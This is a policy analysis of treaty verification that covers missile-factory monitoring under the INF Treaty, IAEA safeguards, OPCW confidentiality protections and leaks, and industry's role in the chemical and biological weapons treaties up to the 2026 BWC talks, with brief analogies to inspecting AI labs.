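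- If the host declared that a large vehicle carried no missile, inspectors could look inside, and the host had to explain any covered object that was big enough to be one.
- If the host declared a missile, inspectors could measure its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened.

Eight openings a year could deter large-scale cheating but might miss a small amount. Suppose a factory ships 80 canisters a year and eight contain banned missiles. Inspectors who open eight canisters at random have a 59 percent chance of finding at least one banned missile. If only one canister contains a banned missile, the chance is 10 percent. An imaging machine could check every canister, which is why the United States did not regard its monitoring as fully operational without one.

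Soviet inspectors had similar rights at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, where a private company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States no longer assembled a missile that looked like a banned one, so it offered the plant for reciprocity. About 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history. The inspectors watched every departure but measured only cargo large enough to be relevant to the treaty.

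This arrangement was much less intrusive for Hercules than a challenge inspection. The inspectors had no right to see its production lines, recipes or offices, and they learned little about a large shipment beyond its size and weight. But they could count departing vehicles for years, which might reveal how busy the plant was.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The American imaging machine, CargoScan, was a large X-ray system, and a cable pulled each railcar through it. It took much longer to install than the rest of the equipment, partly because Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, the machine itself and the operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum on the monitoring equipment. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed.

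Soviet officials raised questions about joint operation, radiation safety and the storage of images on magnetic tape. They wanted the X-ray machine to show only as much of a missile as was needed to establish the missile's dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). Justin Lifflander, who was an inspector there, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried the X-rays might affect the solid fuel.

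On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. The Americans asked to scan it and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to keep it in an inspection building at the gate, where they watched it together for eight days. The factory faced fines for late delivery, which Lifflander recalls had reached $27,000.

On 9 March the Soviets announced that they would move the railcar out. The American commander asked them to open the canister first, and inspectors with torches saw the three stages of what appeared to be an SS-25. The railcar then left without being scanned, as did two more that day. The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the machine ineffective. By the end of March it was scanning missiles, according to the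 history at the Federation of American Scientists.

The Soviet concern about secrecy was reasonable, because an X-ray image can show much more than the length of a stage. The treaty gave inspectors the right to image the contents of a canister without limiting how much the image could show. A better agreement would have specified what the image could show as well as which machine to use, and included a test both sides would accept as proof that the machine was ready.

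Even so, the standing arrangement limited the damage. The Americans could check the missile another way because they had the right to open a canister, and people who had worked together for almost two years could discuss the problem on the spot. Lifflander reports that the United States called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. In a challenge inspection, an eight-day argument would have used up all the inspectors' time inside the plant.

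### When standing access works better than surprise

Advance agreement is most useful when inspectors know where to look and can determine compliance from a narrow measurement. At Votkinsk they needed to check the number and length of a missile's stages, and at Resende mainly the path of the pipes. A plant that makes hundreds of chemicals in the same reactors is harder to cover this way, because a fixed list of measurements may omit one needed to determine compliance.

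Verification is also easier if everything of interest has to pass through one place. A missile in a canister can leave a factory only by a large gate. A guard at a laboratory's gate would achieve much less, because a recipe or a computer file can leave by telephone line.

Both sides must also expect to deal with each other for years. Building dormitories and sensors for one visit would make no sense, and a host has less reason to obstruct inspectors if its own team is living at the other side's factory. Commercial plants rarely have this reciprocal arrangement. An operator has a different reason to cooperate if it needs the IAEA's approval to start work, as Brazil did.

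A treaty also needs a way to handle disputes that its text did not foresee. American and Soviet officials had a permanent commission for this, but Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, argue that such bodies succeed mainly when political leaders want to keep the treaty. In their best example, from a later treaty on long-range missiles, Russia tested what it called a new missile in 2007, although it was essentially an existing one with more warheads, which the treaty did not allow. The two governments agreed to distinguish the two missiles by a red box on the canister. This avoided an argument, but it also shows how a standing body can settle a possible violation by agreeing not to treat it as one.

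Surprise still matters in a standing arrangement. Enrichment plant operators know the route inspectors will take but not the date of the next unannounced visit, and the Soviets did not know which canisters the Americans would ask to open. The best arrangements fix where inspectors go and what they may measure, but leave the timing open. Embedding outside evaluators in AI labs is a similar idea, except that they are stationed inside the company rather than at its gate.

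International inspectorates seem to favour continuous monitoring. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. This may be because permanent bodies can maintain the equipment more easily, so the figure doesn't show that monitoring catches more violations.

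### What it cannot catch

The main weakness of these arrangements is undeclared sites. A centrifuge plant uses about a fiftieth of the electricity of an older gaseous diffusion plant and fits in a much smaller building, so it is easier to hide. In one of Boyer's scenarios, Iran takes a single cylinder of reactor-grade uranium from Natanz to a secret plant with 2,900 centrifuges and produces enough material for a weapon in 140 days.

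That cylinder would need to supply only about 45 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's goal for uranium enriched below 20 percent is to detect the loss of 75 kg within a year, so an operator could take enough for a bomb and stay below the threshold. Inspectors would probably notice a missing cylinder. They would have more trouble detecting small amounts taken from many cylinders, because their quick enrichment measurements have an uncertainty of 5 to 25 percent.

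Missile inspections had the same problem. In March 1990, while the two sides were arguing about CargoScan, it emerged that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a banned type that had once been assembled at Votkinsk. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. Inspectors at the factory gate could not have found missiles that left before inspections began. The treaty also allowed short-notice visits to bases and other facilities, but only those on an agreed list.

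An arrangement designed around known weapons can also miss a new one. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after which each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. Continued inspections at Votkinsk would probably not have helped, because inspectors there looked for ballistic missiles leaving one factory. The accusation depended on whether Russia had tested the new missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher. The dispute lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew and the treaty ended.

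Finally, a host can make the inspectors leave. The IAEA has had no access in North Korea since April 2009 and has had to monitor the reported centrifuge plant at Yongbyon through satellite images and public information, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). Unlike a hidden plant, an expulsion at least gives other governments a clear warning.

Watching declared plants still makes a secret programme harder. If inspectors keep a state from diverting reactor-grade uranium, the state has to start from natural uranium and do all the enrichment in secret. Boyer's hidden plant for this uses 8,692 centrifuges to make enough uranium for two weapons a year, about four times as many as the plant that starts with a stolen cylinder needs for the same output. It also needs a secret source of uranium. That gives intelligence agencies more to find, but a government that finds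 it would still need a right to send inspectors to an undeclared site.

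## Keeping what inspectors learn confidential

Covers and blinded tests keep some secrets from inspectors. But inspectors have to read a plant's records to check its material accounts, and they take some of what they learn back to The Hague. The company then has to rely on the inspectors' organisation to keep that information confidential, and it cannot sue the organisation over a leak.

The basic rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. The U.S. government notes in its analysis of the treaty that the annex is as binding as the treaty's articles. The OPCW (2017) gives the details in a 67-page confidentiality policy.

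### From the plant to the archive

Suppose an inspector at a pesticide plant reads a batch sheet to see how much of a controlled chemical went into the reactor one day in March. The sheet probably lists the other ingredients too. The inspector may ask only for information needed for the inspection, and may not write down anything irrelevant. If the inspection team does so by accident, it must return the record to the host or destroy it while the host watches.

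Dust on a boot or residue in a sampling tube could also reveal what a plant makes, so the host can propose that inspectors change their clothes, clean their equipment or leave a detachable part of it behind. As a last resort, inspectors can leave a whole instrument at the plant.

The simplest protection is to leave documents at the inspected plant. Photographs, plans and process diagrams that inspectors need only there can stay locked up until the next visit, so nobody can steal them from OPCW headquarters. The inspection team must also give the host a copy of whatever it takes away. If the host considers an item confidential and hasn't received a copy, the team can't remove it without the host's consent.

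Confidential material that does reach The Hague gets one of three classifications.

| Level | Harm if it leaks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial | Unpublished production methods, general cost information, most inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Process diagrams, samples and their results, customer lists with quantities sold |

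The state that supplies the information chooses its classification level, so a company has to persuade its own government that a document is sensitive. If the state doesn't choose a level during an inspection, inspectors must treat sensitive information as Highly Protected. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date.

At headquarters, OPCW employees get access to files only for a particular task, regardless of seniority. Highly Protected material also requires written permission in each case. The OPCW keeps a record of who has seen what, and it must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. Where possible, staff store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

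Other governments may be the weakest point in keeping this information confidential. Every member state is entitled to the data it needs to be confident that the others are complying. This includes their declarations, which the OPCW can share even when they are highly classified. Information about a plant can therefore reach more than 190 governments, some of which may own competing companies. Each government must protect the information and explain how it does so if asked, but the OPCW has no right to search its offices. Inspection reports carry less risk because they are allowed to contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff can remove sensitive details before sending them out.

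Making information public is a separate step with stricter rules. The OPCW can publish general information about its work, but it needs a state's consent to publish facts about that state. Sending confidential material to an outside body such as the United Nations requires that consent or a decision by the OPCW's members. Declassifying a document doesn't make it public. Under these rules, consent always comes from the state, so a company that wants a veto needs one under its national law.

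### Who pays for a leak

Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids former staff to disclose confidential information, with no time limit. Five years may be long enough to protect a price list, but a company may use the same manufacturing process for decades. A chemist who moves from the OPCW to a chemical company can't forget what worked at a rival's plant, and it would be hard to prove that the chemist had used that knowledge.

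The Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach or there are other good grounds to suspect one. A company that suspects a leak would normally ask its government to make the allegation. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report. The penalties for breaking the rules do not compensate the company. Current staff face disciplinary action, and former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on future OPCW employment or a cut in entitlements such as their provident fund.

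OPCW staff are normally immune from legal action over their official work. The Director-General can waive this immunity only if a serious breach caused damage and an investigation has found the individual responsible. Even then, a company that lost a secret worth $50 million would be suing one person, perhaps in another country, who could not cover the loss.

The OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by its staff. Its policy leaves compensation to the member states but doesn't require them to pay any.

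The treaty also provides for a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, whom the member states nominate and appoint. It handles disputes between a state and the OPCW. It also handles disputes between states if those states choose to use it or the member states refer the dispute to it. Companies cannot bring a case. The commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only between two states that have both agreed to accept one, so it could not order the OPCW to pay compensation for an inspector's leak.

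The commission is largely untested. The OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had asked the commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024), by the OPCW's deputy director-general, Odette Melono, describes the commission as still practising on invented cases.

There is a good argument for immunity, since without it a government could harass inspectors through its own courts, and a company could sue over a report it disliked. Member states could keep the immunity and still compensate victims of a leak for proven losses from a common fund, though it would be hard to ask for the money now, when the OPCW is short of a quarter of its budget.

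### How American law fills the gaps

Since the OPCW won't pay, a company's best hope is its own government. National law also has to cover leaks by national officials, who see companies' reports before the OPCW does. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) suggests that governments adopt a formal system for marking business secrets, train the people who handle them and punish wrongful disclosure. It argues that this protection would encourage companies to report what the treaty requires.

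The United States passed its main law on the treaty in 1998. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* defines confidential business information as trade secrets and other privileged and confidential commercial or financial information. Examples include a chemical's structure, a plant's operating method, the type or quantity of chemicals it uses or makes, and any sale or shipment. The definition covers practically every figure in the material balance that inspectors check, so the law can't protect companies simply by keeping such information from inspectors.

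The definition comes from a section on liability, which lets a company sue the United States for harm that an OPCW inspector causes. The government is then supposed to recover the money from those responsible, if necessary through sanctions on foreign companies and governments. American taxpayers therefore carry some of the risk that the company would otherwise bear because of the OPCW's immunity. The company would still have to show that the secret leaked through an inspection and not, for instance, through a former employee.

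Before inspectors arrive, owners can also help prepare for negotiating a facility agreement, and they usually watch the talks. The agreement must identify the areas, computers, records and samples that inspectors may examine.

A facility agreement cannot limit an owner's right to refuse an inspection. If the owner refuses, American officials need a warrant, because the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. For a routine inspection, they can seek an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a crime. A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, so officials have to show a judge probable cause to suspect a violation. This could be difficult if the accusing state has kept its best intelligence out of its request.

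The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although using this power would breach the treaty.

The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 on the condition that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The condition protects companies from the risk that a foreign laboratory could learn more from a sample than the treaty requires.

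The treaty forbids reservations, in which a state formally declares that it won't accept part of a treaty. Critics think the American exceptions amount to reservations. If the president can refuse an inspection on security grounds, other leaders can claim the same right, and a state with a hidden weapons plant would be especially likely to use it.

The ban on exporting samples could do more damage in practice, because identifying a new agent requires a full laboratory analysis, which the American rule allows only in the United States. If Russia adopted the same rule, American officials would be unlikely to trust tests of Russian samples done only in Russian laboratories.

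The usual defense of such exceptions is that the United States would not have ratified the treaty without them. This is somewhat persuasive, since the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than the required two-thirds. The treaty might have been much weaker without the United States, which has one of the world's largest chemical industries.

But the reply works better for some exceptions than for others. The warrant rules reflect constitutional limits that the treaty allows for, and the ban on exporting samples was a condition of the Senate's approval. The president's power to refuse inspections became law a year and a half after ratification, so at most it was a concession needed to get the implementing law through Congress.

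The Senate might have accepted a narrower rule on samples. For example, OPCW chemists could watch the analysis in an American laboratory and include a control sample whose contents only they know. That would keep the material in the country and make a false result harder to produce.

### Leaks from the OPCW

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an OPCW inspector passing a company's trade secret to a competitor. The best-documented breach of confidentiality involved the investigation of the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma, Syria.

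The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors had broken the rules. One wanted to show how two gas cylinders had got to the scene. Against instructions, this inspector recruited university professors to help and gave them a USB drive of Highly Protected documents and images. The inspector also sent drafts from a personal Gmail account and showed the finished assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The assessment appeared in May 2019 on a website that disputed the OPCW's findings. The other inspector had discussed confidential material with staff after leaving the organisation.

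The investigators interviewed 29 people and searched email records but could not determine who had sent the assessment to the website. The two inspectors had refused to cooperate. The OPCW responded with compulsory training and a review of its rules.

The second inspector, Brendan Whelan, appealed to a tribunal that hears employment disputes at international organisations. The tribunal awarded Whelan €20,000 because the OPCW had not followed due process, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026). Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction. Whelan regards the outcome as vindication and accuses the OPCW of using confidentiality to silence dissent. Al-Bab replies that the case concerned disciplinary procedure and did not decide what happened at Douma. Al-Bab's reading is more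 convincing, but the outcome is still a problem for the OPCW, which spent years defending a penalty and lost.

The case is still relevant to companies, even though no trade secret leaked and the inspectors were motivated by a dispute over evidence rather than money. Highly Protected files left the building on a USB drive, and an investigation with access to the OPCW's own records could not trace the final leak. An inspector selling a trade secret would presumably hide the leak more carefully than one who wanted colleagues to read an assessment.

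Secrecy also made it harder for the OPCW to defend its findings. It did not name its external experts, partly to protect them from interference, so outsiders could not judge their work. The same secrecy protects a company whose secrets are in an inspection report, but if the report clears the company, the public has to take the result on trust.

Member states can leak information too. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wifi from a car park next to its headquarters. The next day, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. He said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that this was the real poison. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratory's work.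 Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* reports that Russia had obtained the document secretly and that its agents had also been spying on the Swiss laboratory that wrote it.

Staff secrecy agreements don't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing what inspectors learn. Leaving documents at the plant helps, because a thief who gets into the OPCW's network could otherwise take files on hundreds of companies at once, but it doesn't protect samples already sent to an outside laboratory.

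### Spying through inspectors in Iraq and Iran's complaints

The most serious known case involved the UN Special Commission, which searched for Iraq's banned weapons from 1991. It borrowed many experts and much of its equipment from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The commission's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for the United States. By the end of the year, the UN had decided to replace the commission with an inspectorate staffed by UN employees.

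Iraq was obstructing the inspectors and so had reason to exaggerate its complaints about spying, but the reports showed that its fear had a basis. The risk came from governments that lent the inspectors people and equipment, and ordinary confidentiality rules give little protection against this risk. The OPCW faces less of it because it employs its own inspectors. But it still depends on governments for intelligence about hidden sites, and in a challenge inspection the accusing state sends an observer. OPCW policy makes that state responsible for ensuring that the observer keeps secrets and is penalized for any breach.

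Iran has made similar accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2012 its nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, said that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. Iranian officials have also accused it of revealing the identities of nuclear scientists whom attackers later killed or tried to kill. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and officials repeated claims that the agency had given information to Israel.

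There is no public proof that inspectors gave the attackers scientists' names. A 2007 UN sanctions list had already named Abbasi, whom attackers wounded in 2010, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom they killed in 2020. Iran's complaint about leaked documents is better supported. The agency's confidential reports on Iran often reach news organisations on the day member governments receive them, though too many people see these reports for anyone to assume that an inspector leaked them.

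These cases are a poor guide to the risk for a pesticide maker. Intelligence services went to great trouble in Iraq because they wanted to find weapons and weaken a hostile government. Few commercial recipes would justify the same effort. The risk is greater for a company whose technology also has military value, because a foreign state may want it for its own weapons programme.

### What the lack of known commercial leaks shows

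Inspectors could leak secrets without the leaks becoming public. A company that loses a secret may never connect the loss with an inspection years earlier. If it does, it has to persuade its government to complain. Even then, the full report of an OPCW investigation is confidential, and the company may not want customers to know about the loss.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let r be the chance that an inspection leaks a valuable secret, and s the share of such leaks that become public. The chance of hearing about no leaks after N inspections is:

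(1 − r × s)^N

The table uses N = 2,000 because OPCW inspectors had visited more than 2,000 industrial sites by 2014. It shows the highest r that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of no publicly known leaks. The values of s are illustrative.

| Share of leaks that become public | Highest leak rate consistent with no known cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% of inspections |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 3% |
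| 1% | 15% |

The earlier model of notice and access used an assumed leak rate of 2 percent for a visit to a whole site. The absence of known cases rules out that rate only if at least 7.5 percent of leaks become public. It is good evidence against frequent, obvious theft, because angry companies and their governments would probably have complained by now. It is much weaker evidence against leaks such as an inspector remembering one useful temperature and mentioning it to a new employer.

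The OPCW's Director-General already has to report breaches and alleged breaches of confidentiality to the member states each year. The OPCW could also publish how many breaches were alleged and how many investigators confirmed, with separate figures for business information, without exposing any company. Companies could then use these figures to judge the risk, rather than relying only on the absence of a scandal.

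## Gaining industry's consent: the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Confidentiality rules matter only if companies and their governments accept inspections. Chemical manufacturers helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and then supported it. American drug companies opposed part of a similar plan for biological weapons, and the United States rejected the plan in 2001.

### How chemical manufacturers came round

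Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Western companies had sold it some of the ingredients. International pressure after the attacks and better US-Soviet relations revived the treaty talks. The main Western chemical industry associations then began to cooperate, according to Greco. They backed a treaty in principle and concentrated on how it would protect their secrets.

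Diplomats began to meet industry representatives regularly in Geneva. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, many industry associations offered to monitor themselves. In June 1991 the largest associations gave the negotiators a joint paper on how to check that plants weren't making weapons. Companies could comment on the rules while governments were still writing them. Companies in many industrial countries were also accustomed to health and environmental monitoring.

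Industry did not get everything it wanted. CEFIC, the European chemical federation, wanted the proposed "ad hoc" inspections to look only for Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to limit what inspectors would learn. Most Western governments thought this too narrow. Companies also strongly supported facility agreements, but Sweden proposed moving away from them while inspecting more sites. As a compromise, the final treaty kept facility agreements mainly for the more dangerous chemicals.

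### What the trial inspections found

Governments tested the draft rules at their own factories and military sites and reported the results to the other negotiators. According to several of these reports, Greco noted, inspectors and plant staff could solve confidentiality problems quickly only if they cooperated. This gave companies a reason to prefer inspections that carried no accusation. Greco thought random selection of plants would help, since a visit would then not imply that the owner was under suspicion.

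The United States tested an East German idea for challenge inspections in two trials. Inspectors would start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results justified it. A compliant plant might then satisfy them before they reached its most sensitive rooms, though a violator would gain time.

The trial at Monsanto's Luling plant confirmed that an inspection could expose secrets. But before any foreign inspector arrived, the company could find out which labels, records and instruments revealed the most. Like the British rehearsals, these trials are better evidence about protecting secrets than about catching violators.

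### Thresholds and trade

The treaty's thresholds kept the burden on most companies low. The American figures below are government estimates that Pillsbury Madison & Sutro gave its clients in 1997.

| Group | American companies or plants affected | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | About 10 | Start as soon as the plant has made its declaration |
| Schedule 2 | About 100 | First visit within three years of the treaty taking effect |
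| Schedule 3 | About 1,000 | Only above 200 tonnes a year, and at most 20 sites per country each year |
| Other organic chemicals | About 3,000 | None before the treaty's fourth year |

A company that makes 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical reports nothing. At 100 tonnes it files a declaration but gets no routine visit, and at 300 tonnes it might get one. If 400 American sites were above the 200-tonne threshold for routine visits, each would have at most a 5 percent chance of a visit in any year.

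But staying outside the treaty would be expensive. Companies in member states may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members. For the first three years they could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members only with a certificate stating how the buyer would use them, and after that the treaty banned the trade. Schedule 3 exports still need a certificate. More than 70 countries had ratified the treaty by the time it took effect, so an American manufacturer had to weigh the cost of inspections against the loss of foreign customers and suppliers. In the earlier model of notice and access, three visits cost an honest company an expected $2.4 million in leaked secrets. A company that would lose more than this in trade was better off if its country joined.

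The law firm still ranked the loss of business information and intrusive visits by foreigners as its clients' biggest worries, ahead of trade limits and compliance costs. Industry nevertheless supported the treaty because it found the terms tolerable and the alternative worse.

### Why biological plants are harder to inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making or keeping microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, and its secretariat has four full-time staff.

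Inspectors could not simply copy the methods they use at chemical plants, because microbes multiply. If a pesticide maker diverts eight tonnes of a controlled chemical, inspectors can find the gap in its accounts. A material balance is of little use against a biological weapons maker, which could destroy its whole stock except for a few drops in a vial and grow more from those. If the vial held a million bacteria that doubled every hour, there would be about a million billion after 30 hours, roughly what a 1,000-litre fermenter can hold, though real production takes longer.

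Inspectors can learn little from the equipment either. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine or an industrial enzyme can also grow them for a weapon. Chemical reactors can serve both purposes too, but a nerve agent requires particular ingredients that inspectors can trace, while bacteria grow on ordinary nutrients. Drug makers routinely sterilise their vessels between batches, so a clean fermenter is not evidence of a violation.

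Genetic tests can find traces that survive cleaning. A test limited to the DNA of listed agents would protect a company much as the OPCW's blinding software does, but like the software, it could miss new agents. A match may also be innocent, since anthrax bacteria live naturally in soil and vaccine makers may lawfully keep dangerous strains.

Samples are a greater commercial risk at a biotechnology plant than at a chemical plant. A microbe that a company spent years developing to produce a drug cheaply may be its most valuable secret. A competitor who stole a herbicide sample could learn what is in the product but would still have to work out how to make it. With a few living cells of a production strain, the competitor could grow more. Staff could kill the cells before handing over a sample, but the DNA would still show how the company had altered them. Model weights, the learned numbers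 that make up a trained AI model, carry a similar risk because whoever copies them has the model.

Amy Smithson, an American weapons analyst, told the U.S. Senate that chemical weapons are "somewhat easier to monitor" than biological ones. "Somewhat" seems right, because chemical inspectors have quantities to check but also face dual-use equipment and hidden sites.

### The draft protocol

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) held a special conference to consider a study by experts of possible verification measures. The experts had found that every measure had limits but that a combination of on-site and off-site measures could provide useful information. A paper from the conference noted that any measure should protect commercial and national security secrets. The conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and the group worked on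 it from 1995 to 2001.

The draft combined declarations, visits and investigations. States would declare certain facilities and activities. A text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) gave them 60 days for the first declaration, a number in square brackets because states had not yet agreed on it. Inspectors could then visit declared sites without any accusation, either as a general check or to clarify a declaration. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1998) also worked on voluntary visits.

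Under the draft biological weapons protocol, an investigation of a suspected violation could proceed only if an executive council voted to approve it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. The biological draft therefore gave companies more protection against baseless accusations, but it also made justified investigations easier to block.

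Supporters wanted these measures to make a government considering a secret programme less sure that it could hide one. They did not expect any one measure to prove that a country was complying.

### The drug companies' position

Large American drug companies made their case through PhRMA, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America. During the talks, some of its representatives wrote a joint paper with arms control specialists from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS and PhRMA agreed that managed access should apply to everything inspectors did on site, including investigations. They disagreed about visits not prompted by an accusation. The FAS specialists considered these visits essential to an effective protocol, while the industry side thought their value did not justify the risk to confidential information and to a plant's reputation.

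Managed access does little for the second worry. A company can cover a fermenter, but it can't stop a newspaper from reporting that weapons inspectors came to its vaccine plant. Frequent random visits might make such news seem ordinary, as they have in the chemical industry, but the first companies inspected would still face the risk. Drug makers also had less to lose if their country stayed out. Governments could restrict trade in a few weapons ingredients, but cutting off a country's medicines would mainly harm patients.

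European drug companies had similar secrets but were more willing to accept visits under managed access. Britain and several other countries also held trial visits at pharmaceutical and vaccine plants and reported that hosts could protect commercial information. As in the chemical trials, none of the hosts was violating the treaty, so the results addressed PhRMA's concern about secrets better than the US government's doubt that visits would catch violators.

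### Why the United States said no

The chairman's compromise text had wide support when the Ad Hoc Group met in July 2001. Within two days, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed it as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. But the Acronym Institute reported that some diplomats suspected certain delegations of rushing to endorse the text because they expected the United States to reject it.

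The United States rejected the draft on 25 July. Its chief negotiator, Mahley (2001), argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the draft would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" without making compliance easier to verify. The Arms Control Association reported his view that inspections could expose American companies' secrets while having "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at sites abroad that were violating the treaty. Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, reported that the government also feared for its defences against biological attack and for international export controls.

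Two weeks earlier, another State Department official had told Congress that the convention was "inherently difficult to verify". Lacey (2001) argued that catching violators depended on national intelligence, and that an international organisation would find verification especially hard.

James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told the same hearing that the protocol was imperfect but would still improve American security, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001), an official copy of Mahley's testimony. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the rejection "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*.

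Suppose, in the earlier model, that one visit to a guilty plant has a 5 percent chance of detecting the violation. Three visits then have a 14 percent chance, which is enough to deter a government only if it would lose about six times as much from exposure as it would gain from the weapons. The American doubts about visits were therefore reasonable. But the plan also included declarations, which would have given intelligence agencies something to compare with their own information, and an undeclared laboratory would itself have been grounds for suspicion. The United States was right that the protocol could not reliably catch violators, but this doesn't show that the protocol would have been worse than having no inspections.

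### Whether commercial secrecy was decisive

Industry had influence. In May 2001, when a confidential government review recommended rejection, Democracy Now! named biotechnology and drug companies among the treaty's most powerful opponents. Mahley also made business secrets a prominent part of the case against the draft.

But the government went further than the companies had in their joint paper with the scientists, where industry's objection was to visits without an accusation. If those visits had been the main obstacle, the United States could have asked the negotiators to remove them and keep declarations and investigations. Mahley instead said it could not support the text "even with changes". Removing the visits would not have settled its concerns about biodefence and export controls, or its doubts that the convention could be verified.

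Britain, France and Germany also had large drug industries, but they supported the text, so commercial secrecy alone can't explain the American decision. The talks might have failed even without that decision, because some states were refusing to agree to any text until they got what they wanted on other matters.

Secrecy was probably one of several objections, and not the decisive one. Industry may have mattered more by withholding its support. Chemical manufacturers had urged the US Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no similarly influential industry had a reason to campaign for the biological protocol.

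### The talks in 2026

Members did not seriously return to verification for two decades. In 2021 the United States proposed a working group on strengthening the convention, including measures to "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events, which reports on the meetings. A review conference created such a group in 2022. It decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would create another group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones, but would not itself introduce inspections. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site checks and rapid investigations of alleged violations. The draft says verification should not harm intellectual property, and investigations should balance effectiveness against "confidential proprietary rights". It also encourages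 states to test possible measures with the relevant industries and report what they learn, as governments did before the chemical treaty.

The working group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and added a session in February, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Verification was still in dispute when it met again in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" and that India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally. Iran and Russia had objected to the report in recent sessions.

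On the last day, a Dutch diplomat offered a compromise on what the new group should discuss. According to a United Nations transcript, the compromise followed the convention's list of what is banned: prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. The members accepted it within minutes, probably because it didn't settle what inspectors could see or how companies could protect themselves.

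CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the session members had agreed 93.5 percent of the report's text, either formally or in informal talks. All of it remains provisional until they adopt the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls as deeply contested. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports. That dispute, which was also part of the 2001 failure, has little to do with what an inspector might see in a factory.

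The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). Under the 2025 draft, the new group would normally report to the review conference expected in 2032, so binding inspection rules are unlikely before then. Governments and drug companies could use the time to run more demanding trials than those of the 1990s. If some host plants concealed a harmless stand-in for a banned microbe, the trials could measure how often inspectors find it as well as how many commercial secrets they learn.

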